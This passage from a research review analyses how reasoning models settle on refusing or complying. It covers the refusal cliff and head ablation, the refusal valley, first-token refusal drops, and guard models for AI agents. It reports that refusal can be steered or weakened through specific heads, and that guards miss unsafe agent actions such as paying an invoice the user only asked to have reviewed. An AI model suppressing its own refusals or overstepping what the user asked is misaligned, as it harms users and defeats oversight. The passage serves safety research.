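StepFlow did best in 35 of 36 comparisons with five alternatives: a prompt that asks for a plan, a one-sentence hint, forcing the model to reason for longer, and two other ways of changing attention. The exception was the 14B model on AMC 2023, where longer reasoning scored 90.0% and StepFlow 89.7%.

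StepFlow makes generation 30% to 37% slower. On the two AIME sets combined, it raised the 32B R1 model's score from 63.8% to 70.6%, while spending the same extra computation on longer chains gave 65.0%. Majority voting over eight solutions reached 70.2% but used eight times the original computation.

The reported uncertainty is probably too small. For GPT-OSS on AIME 2025, the 95% intervals are about 4 points either side of the average. That is the width expected from 480 independent problems, but the model attempted only 30 problems, 16 times each.

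### Does the repair confirm the diagnosis?

StepFlow's accuracy gains do not show that shallow lock-in and deep decay caused the errors. One alternative to StepFlow was to give the models the hint "Wait, maybe using Python here is a good idea", though they could not run Python. On GPQA-Diamond, the hint raised the 7B model's accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 8.5 for StepFlow. The hint was not meant to repair information flow, so a large gain is weak evidence that such a repair was necessary.

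The diagnostic method, Step-Saliency, uses gradients, whereas the correction, StepFlow, uses only attention. StepFlow can therefore change a head whose saliency was normal and miss one whose saliency was abnormal. It did shift the saliency maps in the intended direction on the wrong AIME 2025 solutions, but giving the question more attention will tend to increase its saliency even when this doesn't improve the answer.

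Xu and colleagues themselves call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved". One piece of evidence they offer is that the two components work best together, as in this test on GPT-OSS at medium effort:

| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Attention correction only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Residual only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
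| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

The StepFlow paper also reports that the method helped most when applied to the bottom and top quarters of the layers, and less when the bottom and top bands each covered a third or a half. But every version included the bottom and top quarters. Testing whether these layers are special would require applying StepFlow to the middle layers alone, or swapping its two components.

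The paper's third argument concerns the kinds of errors StepFlow corrected. About 72% involved a lost intermediate result or a forgotten premise, and only 10% to 14% involved a wrong approach. These figures aren't good evidence unless we know how common each kind was among all the errors. If lost results and forgotten premises made up 72% of all errors, StepFlow wasn't selective. The number of cases is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 60, the number of problems in both AIME sets combined.

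A robustness check provides better evidence. With step boundaries placed at random, GPT-OSS's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 70.3% to 66.8%, almost exactly its score with the attention correction alone. The residual therefore seems to help only when it summarises a real step. This suggests that its content matters, but not that lacking it caused the original errors.

The paper's worked example of a repair is unconvincing. With StepFlow, the model calculates a temperature ratio of 0.833 but then chooses option B, which is 0.75, instead of option C, which is 0.83. The answer counts as correct because the answer key lists B, but the model didn't reach it by carrying its calculated result through to the end of the chain.

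A stronger test would induce shallow lock-in in solutions that were going well and check whether the same errors appeared. StepFlow also has a clear limit, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with a geometry problem. The model's solution started from the wrong assumption that a rhombus was aligned with the axes, and StepFlow only helped carry that assumption forward.

### Tracing a single wrong step

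Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, come closer to a causal test by examining individual steps. They built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. The classifier's AUC was 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative, but only 0.70 on school maths word problems.

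A classifier trained on arithmetic scored just 0.57 on the word problems. Different tasks therefore seem to produce different signs of failure, which is a reason to doubt that one or two patterns explain most reasoning errors.

In one case, the model evaluated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The graph showed a highly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When Zhao and colleagues set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. The feature clearly contributed to the mistake, but because it is in the last layer, it may mostly have carried out a decision already formed in lower layers. The team also corrected another error by strengthening a feature, but they describe these experiments as exploratory case studies.

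### FlowTracer: using flow to assign credit

Information flow can also guide training. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, GRPO, a common method, gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame, whether the token was decisive or filler. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) propose FlowTracer, which gives extra weight to tokens that seem to carry information from the question to the answer.

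FlowTracer averages the attention weights over all heads in the middle third of the layers. This gives one weight $W_{ij}$ for each link from an earlier position $j$ to a later position $i$. It then works backwards from the answer to calculate how much of each token's influence can reach it:

$$h(j) = \sum_{i>j} W_{ij}\,h(i)$$

The value of $h$ at the answer is 1. Each token then divides its flow among later tokens in the proportions

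$$W'_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}\,h(i)}{h(j)}$$

which always add up to 1. Suppose two later tokens each attend to a number with weight 0.4, and their own values of $h$ are 0.5 and 0.1. The number's value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24. It sends 0.20 / 0.24, or 83%, of its flow to the first token and 17% to the second. A token that leads nowhere receives nothing, however much attention connects it to the number. FlowTracer starts with an equal amount of flow at each question token, sends it forward in these proportions, and scores each token by how much passes through it.

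This avoids some problems of raw attention, but the graph still leaves out what the heads copy. It also merges the layers, so a path can use a link from a high layer and then one from a lower layer. Under the routing rule, information can take such a path only if the model writes it down in between.

To test the scores, Dong and colleagues cut off Qwen3-4B's solutions at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the earlier tokens and let the model continue.

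| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Switched between correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |

The ranking clearly picks out tokens that affect the model's output. But any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, so in about two thirds of the changes in the last row, the answer must have been wrong both before and after. In one example, blocking high-flow tokens made the model lose track of the problem and repeat itself, which could indicate general damage.

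### Results of training with FlowTracer

During training, FlowTracer multiplies the credit or blame for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow by 1.5. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and maximum length | GRPO | Extra credit by attention | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1,000 tokens | 37.1% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | 44.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
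| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 tokens | 39.4% | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 tokens | 50.3% | 50.9% | 52.5% |

The advantage grew with longer reasoning in the smaller model, but in the larger one it shrank from about 4 points to about 2, contrary to Dong and colleagues' statement that it grows. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, FlowTracer raised the 4B model from 52.6% to 63.2%, while giving extra credit based on attention reached 60.4%. FlowTracer adds only 2% to 5% to the time each training step takes.

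The method's accuracy depends on which tokens get extra credit and how much they get. In the 8B model, giving extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the lowest flow reduced average accuracy to 37.8%, below that of ordinary GRPO. In the 4B model, doubling the credit instead of multiplying it by 1.5 reduced accuracy to 33.3%.

Dong and colleagues describe high-flow tokens as the backbone of reasoning, but many of them are punctuation marks and line breaks. When they gave extra credit only to such delimiters, the 4B model still reached 38.8%, most of the way from 37.1% to 39.4%. The model may gather the result of a step at a delimiter, much as words that begin a new step stood out in the mutual information study. But the gain does not show that FlowTracer can distinguish a good inference from a bad one.

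The paper acknowledges that a reward for the final answer can't distinguish useful steps from the reasoning that led to a wrong result, so a correct calculation in a failed solution may receive extra blame. The method also needs a clearly marked answer, which open-ended writing and tasks involving tools may not have. Attention may also become noisier in chains of 16,000 tokens or more.

A more direct way to judge a step is to have the model finish the solution many times from just before the step and from just after it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes VinePPO, which estimates the value of a partial solution as the average reward of such continuations. If 8 out of 10 continuations succeed from before a step and only 3 out of 10 from after it, the step probably did harm, whatever the attention weights look like. This method takes more compute than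 FlowTracer because it needs several new continuations for every position tested, while FlowTracer needs one extra forward pass for the whole solution.

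## At what point in its reasoning does a model settle on refusing or complying?

Researchers have studied when a model settles on refusing a request by having it complete the same partial chain of thought many times. The more the completions vary between refusing and complying, the less settled the decision was at that point. A chat model that doesn't write a chain of thought has to decide before it writes the first word of its response. A reasoning model could decide while it processes the request, at any sentence of the chain, or where the chain ends and the response begins, and there is evidence for each.

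Researchers judge whether a model refused by its final response alone. A response that helps with a request counts as compliance even if the chain of thought before it discussed the request's dangers at length.

### Does the choice of chain affect the outcome?

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same request can lead to different chains of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used this randomness to test whether the chain affects the response. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five existing test sets. For this experiment they added 500 more borderline prompts, because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused much of the original set. Four open models wrote five chains for each prompt and five responses for each chain. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four, then scored every response from 0 (a refusal) to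 1 (a specific and convincing answer).

The test compares the spread of these scores, measured as a standard deviation, before and after fixing the chain. Suppose a prompt leads to two chains, and every response after one chain scores 0 while every response after the other scores 1. With two responses per chain, the spreads are

$$\sigma(0,0,1,1) = 0.5, \qquad \sigma(0,0) = \sigma(1,1) = 0$$

The spread is 0.5 when only the prompt is fixed and 0 once the chain is fixed too, so the chain accounts for all the variation. If the chain made no difference, the responses that follow a single chain would vary about as much as all the responses together. The table gives the averages over all prompts.

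| Model | Average score | Spread, prompt fixed | Spread, prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop comes from how the spread is calculated. If 24 of the 25 responses to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1, the overall spread is 0.20. Four of the five chains then have a spread of 0 and the other has 0.40, for an average of 0.08. That is a drop of more than half, even though one unusual response is no evidence that the chain mattered. The halving in the two R1-Distill models is therefore weaker evidence that the chain matters than it seems. The drop in GPT-OSS is far too large to explain this way.

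Each model also had some prompts where the spread fell from about 0.5 to about 0, which supports the stronger conclusion that the hidden states before the chain can't have fixed the outcome for these prompts. Those hidden states are the same in every run because the prompt is the same. If some chains always end in refusal and others always end in compliance, the difference has to come from the tokens in the chain.

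Such prompts are a minority, at least in GPT-OSS. If every prompt were either completely consistent or evenly split, an average spread of 0.045 would mean that 9% were evenly split. But a consistent outcome doesn't show when the model decided. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during its chain of thought and still make the same decision every time.

### One sentence or many?

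To find where in the chain the outcome forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut chains after the first sentence, after the second, and so on, and had the model finish the chain and respond ten times from each cut. For each of two models, they sampled 32 of the prompts where the chain clearly mattered, meaning that the spread was at least 0.43 for the prompt alone and at most 0.03 after fixing the chain. This selection ensures that the spread starts high and ends near zero, so the informative part is how it falls in between.

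In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the start of the chain of thought, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually as the chain went on.

The Llama model's early commitment was sensitive to small differences in wording. Yamaguchi and colleagues took several opening sentences that the model had written for the same request and had it continue from each one 15 times. For one request, the average score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across five openings that meant nearly the same thing. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Other openings had averages such as 0.32, 0.48 and 0.60, so even on these selected prompts the first sentence didn't always determine the outcome.

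Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the difference between the two models. A distilled model learns to imitate another model's chains, so it may pick up the appearance of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS, by contrast, was trained to reason about safety policies in its chain. But the two models also differ in size and architecture, and one model of each kind is too few to separate these explanations. The comparison also measures position as a share of the chain, so a model that commits after the first sentence of a five-sentence chain will seem slower than one that commits after the first sentence of fifty.

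### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a model's eventual refusal or compliance can be predicted from the start of its reasoning. They gave 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones, many of which superficially resembled harmful requests, to Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the result of that vote from the final-layer hidden state at the first token of the reasoning chain.

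They report AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the studies of early answers, where 0.5 means guessing. The scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models, apparently for the harmful and benign pools taken separately. With the two pools combined, the scores were higher:

| Model | AUROC, pools combined | AUROC from the first token's text, pools combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 |
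| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 |

Combining the pools makes prediction easier because the models refuse harmful prompts more often than benign ones, so a probe that only distinguished harmful from benign prompts would beat chance. Scoring the pools separately avoids this problem, but a similar one remains within each pool. GPT-OSS refused 58% of the prompts in one benign test set and only 3% in another, so a probe could score well by recognising the style of a test set.

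The last column shows that the first word of the chain doesn't reveal the outcome, but it doesn't show how well a classifier could predict the outcome from the wording of the request. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much the probe detects a decision and how much it detects the kinds of request the model tends to refuse.

The probe also made mistakes despite its high AUROC. When it labeled each case as a refusal or a compliance, its balanced accuracy, which weights both outcomes equally, was 76% to 88%.

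The prediction becomes possible late in the prompt. Ri and colleagues trained probes at 20 positions across the prompt and found only a weak signal until a sharp rise near the end. This is partly expected, since only the last positions can draw on the whole request. The model also starts its reply from there, so that is where information about how to reply is most useful.

Later positions can't read the final-layer state that the probe examined, because of the routing rule. If the early signal influences the response, it must also exist in lower layers or affect which words the model writes.

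### The refusal valley

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the eventual refusals and compliances were at each point of the chain. They compared the average hidden state of the refusals, $\mu_R$, with that of the compliances, $\mu_C$, and divided by the variation within the two groups, $V_R$ and $V_C$:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{V_R(t) + V_C(t)}$$

This ratio was high at the first token, low through the middle of the chain and high again at the end, a pattern the researchers call the refusal valley. It also appeared in five other models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

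The ratio can be low in the middle of a chain even if the model hasn't become undecided, because it also falls when the states within each group vary more. Suppose the two averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1. The ratio is 4 / 2 = 2. If the averages stay the same but each variance rises to 4, the ratio falls to 4 / 8 = 0.5. The variance is likely to rise because chains from one model tend to begin with the same few words but discuss different things halfway through. States in the final layer depend heavily on the next word, so they will vary with the topic.

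The recovery at the end may also have a simple explanation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may detect a word the model is about to write rather than a settled decision. At the end of a chain, the model is about to begin its response, and refusals often begin with stock phrases. This objection is weaker at the first token, because the next few words are much the same whether the model ends up refusing or complying.

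### How much does the rest of the chain change?

A predictable outcome isn't necessarily a fixed one, so Ri and colleagues also tested how open it remained. For each prompt they sampled eight chains and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final responses from each shortened chain. If a share $q$ of the eight are refusals, the continuation variance is

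$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all eight responses agree, 0.44 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. Eight fair coin flips would give 0.875 on average. In all four models, the average was below 0.2 after 20% of the chain and fell further after that.

Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking mostly continues in the direction set by the opening. Their measure supports this only in part, because it compares responses only with others from the same point in the chain. If all eight responses refuse after 20% of the chain and all eight comply after 100%, the variance is zero at both points, even though the outcome has reversed. The model also seems to have had to respond immediately from each shortened chain, so it couldn't think further and change course.

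A coin flip is also a lenient comparison, because many prompts lead to the same outcome in every run and the variance might have been low even without a chain of thought. Every prefix contains at least 20% of a chain, so the result is equally consistent with a decision before the chain and a decision in its first sentence.

Turning thinking off gives a more direct comparison. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the pool of prompts. Thinking didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both.

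### Deliberation that doesn't change the outcome

Chains about sensitive requests sometimes seem to lean towards refusing in one sentence and towards helping in a later one. To test whether these swings matter, Ri and colleagues sampled four chains for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label the stance of every sentence. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one swing.

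They then cut the chain just before and just after each swing and sampled 100 final responses at both points. If 50 responses are refusals before a swing towards refusing and 80 are refusals after it, the swing has moved the outcome by 30 percentage points in the same direction as the text. But depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect, and the researchers call these performative.

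About three quarters of all swings occurred when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of the responses would have gone the same way. Some of these swings couldn't have changed the results, because if all 100 responses are already refusals, a swing back towards refusing can't produce more. A better test of whether the model will reconsider would count only swings away from the locked outcome.

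The swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction of the text, in 87% to 98% of cases. The models also differed in how often their swings mattered:

| Model | Swings per chain | Swings per chain with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS swung between refusing and complying least often, but 28% of its swings had an effect, compared with 8% in Qwen3. This fits the gradual commitment that Yamaguchi and colleagues observed in GPT-OSS.

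Adding safety reminders to the chain of thought didn't make the model deliberate more. Ri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on Olmo, and each reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 71% to between 31% and 38%. But refusals of benign requests rose from 21% to between 44% and 49%, and swings with a significant effect became more than 60% less frequent. The reminders seem to have made the model more likely to refuse in general rather than better at judging each request.

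### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite when they study what happens at the end of the chain. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, they trained a linear probe on last-layer states to distinguish refusals from normal responses. They then applied it at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain, while the models processed harmful requests.

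In models with poor safety records, the probe's refusal score rose gradually and levelled off at about the same level as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, where the model ends its reasoning before responding. This drop, which the researchers call the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

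Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. But the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and the normal responses from ordinary conversations, so the two groups differed in subject as well as in outcome. The probe may therefore give a high score to any text about something dangerous. In that case the plateau would show that the model detects dangerous content, which isn't the same as intending to refuse.

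A small study of medical models supports this distinction. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated the models' internal signals into words and compared 14 clinical requests that ended in refusal with 6 that ended in compliance. Safety concerns appeared in both groups, which shows that a model can register a danger and still comply. Explicit refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading the request, but in all 14 once it was responding. It appeared in none of the 6 compliant responses. Twenty cases are too few to establish a general rule.

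Yin and colleagues also looked for the cause of the cliff. They passed each attention head's output at the end of the chain through the probe, and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score. Ablating a few of these brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to compliance. It doesn't show that the model had decided to refuse before the heads took effect, because removing heads that oppose refusal could make refusal more likely whether or not it had.

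Their other test is more informative about timing. When they cut the thinking short and forced the model to respond, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. The reasoning itself therefore seems to make compliance more likely in these models, which is hard to explain if the outcome was fixed before the reasoning began.

### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the other end of the chain. They compared three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. From each chat model they extracted a refusal vector $v_l$ for every layer, and they measured the refusal signal at token position $t$ as the average over all $L$ layers:

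$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} h_{l,t} \cdot v_l$$

While the models processed harmful prompts, the signals in each pair were partly aligned. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat model and fell sharply in the reasoning model. The gap between them widened by 189% of the average signal strength in the Llama pair, 100% in the larger Qwen pair and 20% in the smaller Qwen pair.

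The two models' first tokens aren't fully comparable. The chat model's first token begins its response, so any refusal has to start there. The reasoning model's first token begins its chain of thought, which nearly always opens with a word such as "Okay", even when the model later refuses. The drop may therefore reflect this agreeable opening, which wouldn't by itself commit the model to helping.

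Yang and colleagues intervened at this position to test its importance. When they forced the chain to begin with a single safety-related word, the rate of harmful answers fell from 37% to 4% in the 8B Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the 7B Qwen model. Adding the refusal vector at the same position reduced the rate to 7% and 15%, respectively. For many requests that these models would have fulfilled, the outcome could evidently still change after the prompt.

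These results don't show that the drop causes the harmful answers, since a push towards refusing might work at later positions too. Yang and colleagues compared two positions for a learned safety token. It worked well just before the chain and not at all at the start of the prompt, but they didn't try it halfway through the chain. Where it worked, the token also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 13% to 37% in the Qwen model.

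### Following a safety signal from step to step

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, developed a method called Concept Walk to track a safety signal through a whole chain. They built pairs of requests to a music assistant, one safe and one unsafe, and subtracted the average hidden state for the safe requests from the average for the unsafe ones. This gave them a safety direction $v$ at one layer. For each step $s$ of a chain, they averaged the hidden states of the step's tokens to get $h_s$, and calculated how closely it pointed in that direction:

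$$\alpha_s = \frac{h_s \cdot v}{\lVert h_s \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

In Qwen3-4B, unsafe requests started with a much stronger signal than safe ones, as expected. The researchers then inserted a flawed step near the middle of each reasoning chain, such as an argument for the opposite conclusion, and let the model write the rest. They called a case "hard" if the flawed step changed the outcome and "easy" if it didn't. The signal stayed shifted for several steps in hard cases but soon returned to its earlier course in easy ones.

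The contrast partly results from the experiment's design, because the hard cases are defined as those where the model's final decision followed the flawed step. After such a step, the model writes different text, and the hidden states will reflect that text whether or not the signal influences the outcome. The experiment does show that, for some requests, reasoning halfway through the chain can still change whether the model helps. The clearest results come from harmless requests, since few unsafe ones remained after filtering.

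Concept Walk would probably miss the refusal cliff. It averages over each whole step, which can hide a change that lasts a few tokens, and it leaves out the top fifth of the layers, where the cliff is likely to be largest.

### Do these findings conflict?

The studies differ in so many ways that their results could all be correct:

| Finding | Prompts | What the researchers measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
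| Early or gradual commitment | 32 per model whose outcome depends on the chain | Outcomes after resampling | None, only text |
| First-token prediction and refusal valley | Harmful and benign | Difference between eventual refusals and compliances | Final |
| Refusal cliff | Harmful | Similarity to refusals of harmful requests | Last, with a comparison across layers |
| Drop at the first token | Harmful | Strength of a chat model's refusal vectors | Average of all |
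| Sustained or brief shifts | Requests for playlists | Similarity to unsafe requests | One, below the top fifth |

The model R1-Distill-Llama-8B appears in four of these five rows, so differences between models can't explain everything. It has a refusal valley, a refusal cliff and a drop at the first token, and on some prompts its first sentence decides the outcome. An invented example shows how these can coexist. Suppose a single refusal score ran from 0 to 10, and the model received two harmful requests:

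| | End of prompt | First token | Middle of chain | End of chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request it will refuse | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Request it will fulfil | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Both scores fall by 5 at the first token, which produces the drop that Yang and colleagues found. The scores still differ by 2, so a probe can still predict the outcomes. In the middle of the chain, both scores are high, as on the plateau before the cliff, but they are equal, which produces the valley in the difference between the groups. At the end, the second score drops at the cliff and the difference returns. The real studies used different directions in the hidden states, so their figures don't belong on one scale. The example shows only that the patterns don't contradict each other.

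Researchers disagree about whether the chain matters mostly because they chose different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, and a probe can do well on such a set if most prompts get the same outcome each time. By the earlier estimate, 9% of prompts are evenly split for GPT-OSS. A probe that predicted all the consistent prompts and guessed on the rest would be right about 95% of the time, even if the chain alone decided every outcome in that 9%. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied evenly split prompts when they resampled sentence by sentence.

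Other decisions by reasoning models can also be predictable without being fixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues used a model's hidden states to predict whether it would call an external tool, sometimes before its chain of thought began. Steering still reversed 7% to 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and test.

Not every decision is predictable so early. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Three quarters of the way through its reasoning chain, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of at most 0.68, barely better than a classifier that used only the text. At the end of the chain, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. The paper warns that a probe at the end may be detecting what the model has just written. The same could be true of probes that predict refusal at the end of a chain.

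Refusal seems to depend on both the hidden states and the text of the chain of thought. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions that weaken refusal in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their effects indicate that the states and the text each carry part of the refusal, and that the text reinforces it.

The point of decision is hardest to locate when a model always refuses a request. Resampling from any point in the chain gives a refusal, whether the model had decided by the end of the prompt or reasoned its way to the same conclusion each time. To tell these apart, researchers would have to insert contrary reasoning at different points and find when it no longer changes the outcome. Even then, a continued refusal would not prove that the decision was already fixed, because the model may have reconsidered the request and reached the same conclusion.

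## Which layers hold safety-relevant judgements, and do they drive behaviour?

Resampling a chain of thought can show at which sentence a model settles on refusing, but not which layers are responsible. To find those layers, researchers usually compare the model's hidden states in safe and unsafe cases and look for the depth at which they differ most. Only an intervention can show whether that difference affects the model's behaviour.

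### Where safe and unsafe reasoning separate

Tong, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CoT is Not the Chain of Truth*, compared hidden states in this way. They asked three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write fake news and sorted the results into three groups.

| Label | Chain of thought | Final response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Works towards the fake story | Goes along with the request |
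| Potentially unsafe | Contains material that someone could reuse | Refuses |
| Safe | Contains nothing of use | Refuses |

About 80% of the chains fell into the first two groups. The paper presents this as the share of chains that contain a risk even though the model refuses, but the figure also counts cases where the model complied. If, for example, 50% of the cases were unsafe, 30% potentially unsafe and 20% safe, the share among refusals would be 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%.

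To find the layers involved, the team recorded the hidden state $h^k$ at the last token of each prompt $x$ and at every layer $k$. They then compared pairs of prompts:

$$d_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe, unsafe}}\big[\theta(h^k(x_s), h^k(x_u))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe, safe}}\big[\theta(h^k(x_s), h^k(x_s'))\big]$$

The first term compares a prompt that led to a safe chain with one that led to an unsafe chain. The second compares two prompts that both led to safe chains, which corrects for the ordinary variation among prompts. The paper defines $\theta$ as cosine similarity, but $d_k$ would then be highest where the two groups are most alike. The formula makes sense only if $\theta$ is an angle or some other distance.

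The team then chose the three neighbouring layers with the highest average $d_k$ and called them safety-critical. Suppose a model has six layers with $d_k$ values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. The four possible sets of three neighbouring layers have averages of 0.06, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.10, so the method selects layers 3 to 5.

In the tested models, the selected bands were at middle depth. The method always returns three adjacent layers, even when the contrast is spread evenly over half the model, so the selection alone doesn't support the paper's claim that the critical decisions are concentrated in a few adjacent layers. In the example, layer 6 has nearly as much contrast as layer 5 but falls outside the band.

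A high value of $d_k$ may not even mean that the two groups have different averages. With squared distance as the measure, the formula becomes

$$d_k = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_U \rVert^2 + V_U - V_S$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ are the average states of the safe and unsafe groups and $V_S$ and $V_U$ are the variances within them. If the averages are identical but the variances are 1 and 3, the contrast is still 2. A comparison between pairs of unsafe prompts would reveal this, but the formula doesn't include one.

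### From layers to attention heads

Within the selected band, Tong and colleagues looked for the attention heads whose behaviour differs between safe and unsafe reasoning. They used the Jacobian of the softmax function, which turns a head's raw scores $z$ into its attention weights $p$:

$$J = \frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

This measures how much a head's attention would shift if its raw scores changed slightly. It has little to do with the J-lens, despite the similar name.

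The team computed three quantities from this matrix. "Stability" is the largest shift in attention that a small change in the scores can cause. "Geometry" is how much the most sensitive direction varies from prompt to prompt, and "energy" is how concentrated the response is in a few directions. They expected deceptive reasoning to involve heads that are more sensitive, less consistent and less concentrated.

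The first measure mostly reflects how a head divides its attention. A head that splits its attention equally between two tokens has a sensitivity of 0.5, the highest possible value. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the sensitivity is 0.18, and with equal attention to 100 tokens it is only 0.01. The sensitivity doesn't depend on what the head copies, so a head could score as fragile because it splits its attention between two unimportant tokens, such as commas.

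These measures can help researchers choose which heads to test, but showing that a head contributes to unsafe reasoning requires an intervention, such as Yin and colleagues' ablation at the refusal cliff.

### A distinction that the output misses

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied whether models can recognise unsafe actions by AI agents, which use tools to search, send messages or make payments. Developers often use a second model, called a guard, to read what an agent has done and label it safe or unsafe. Most guards were trained to detect harmful content, but an agent's action can be unsafe without containing any. For example, an agent might pay the right amount to the right company when the user had only asked it to review the invoice.

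The researchers tested three guards on pairs of records with exactly the same messages and final action. The unsafe version differed only in that the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information. They measured how often each guard gave the unsafe version the higher risk score, which guessing would do half the time. All three guards did no better than chance, though they ranked more than 70% of pairs correctly when the pairs differed in harmful content.

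Inside the same guards, a simple difference-of-averages direction ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and up to 98% in the general-purpose models that developers build such guards from. The signal was strongest in intermediate layers and weakened towards the output. When the researchers made the same edit to the description of a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction wasn't just detecting an edited description.

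This is unusually clear evidence that a model can contain a judgement without using it. From the internal readings alone, one would conclude that the guards detect unsafe tool use, but their verdicts do not reflect it.

The guards also don't have one general representation of danger. The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly at right angles through most layers. Noisy estimates don't explain this, since directions for the same risk, computed from separate halves of the data, had similarities of up to 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model. A direction for one kind of risk was also less accurate on the other. A claim that certain layers "represent safety" should therefore specify the kind of risk.

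### TACIT's probes

Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build TACIT, a guard that takes its verdict from a model's hidden states instead of its text. The basic version is a linear probe on one layer of an unmodified model. They measured its performance by macro-F1, which averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes so that the more common class doesn't dominate.

On Qwen3-4B, the probe's score peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was still 79.0 at the last layer. The selected probe's average over the six test sets is uncertain by about 1.9 points either way, so this gap is weak evidence that layer 22 is special. We should expect scores to stay fairly flat after the layer where a judgement forms, because the residual stream carries earlier results to later layers.

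| Method | Trained on part of each test set | Tested on sets absent from training |
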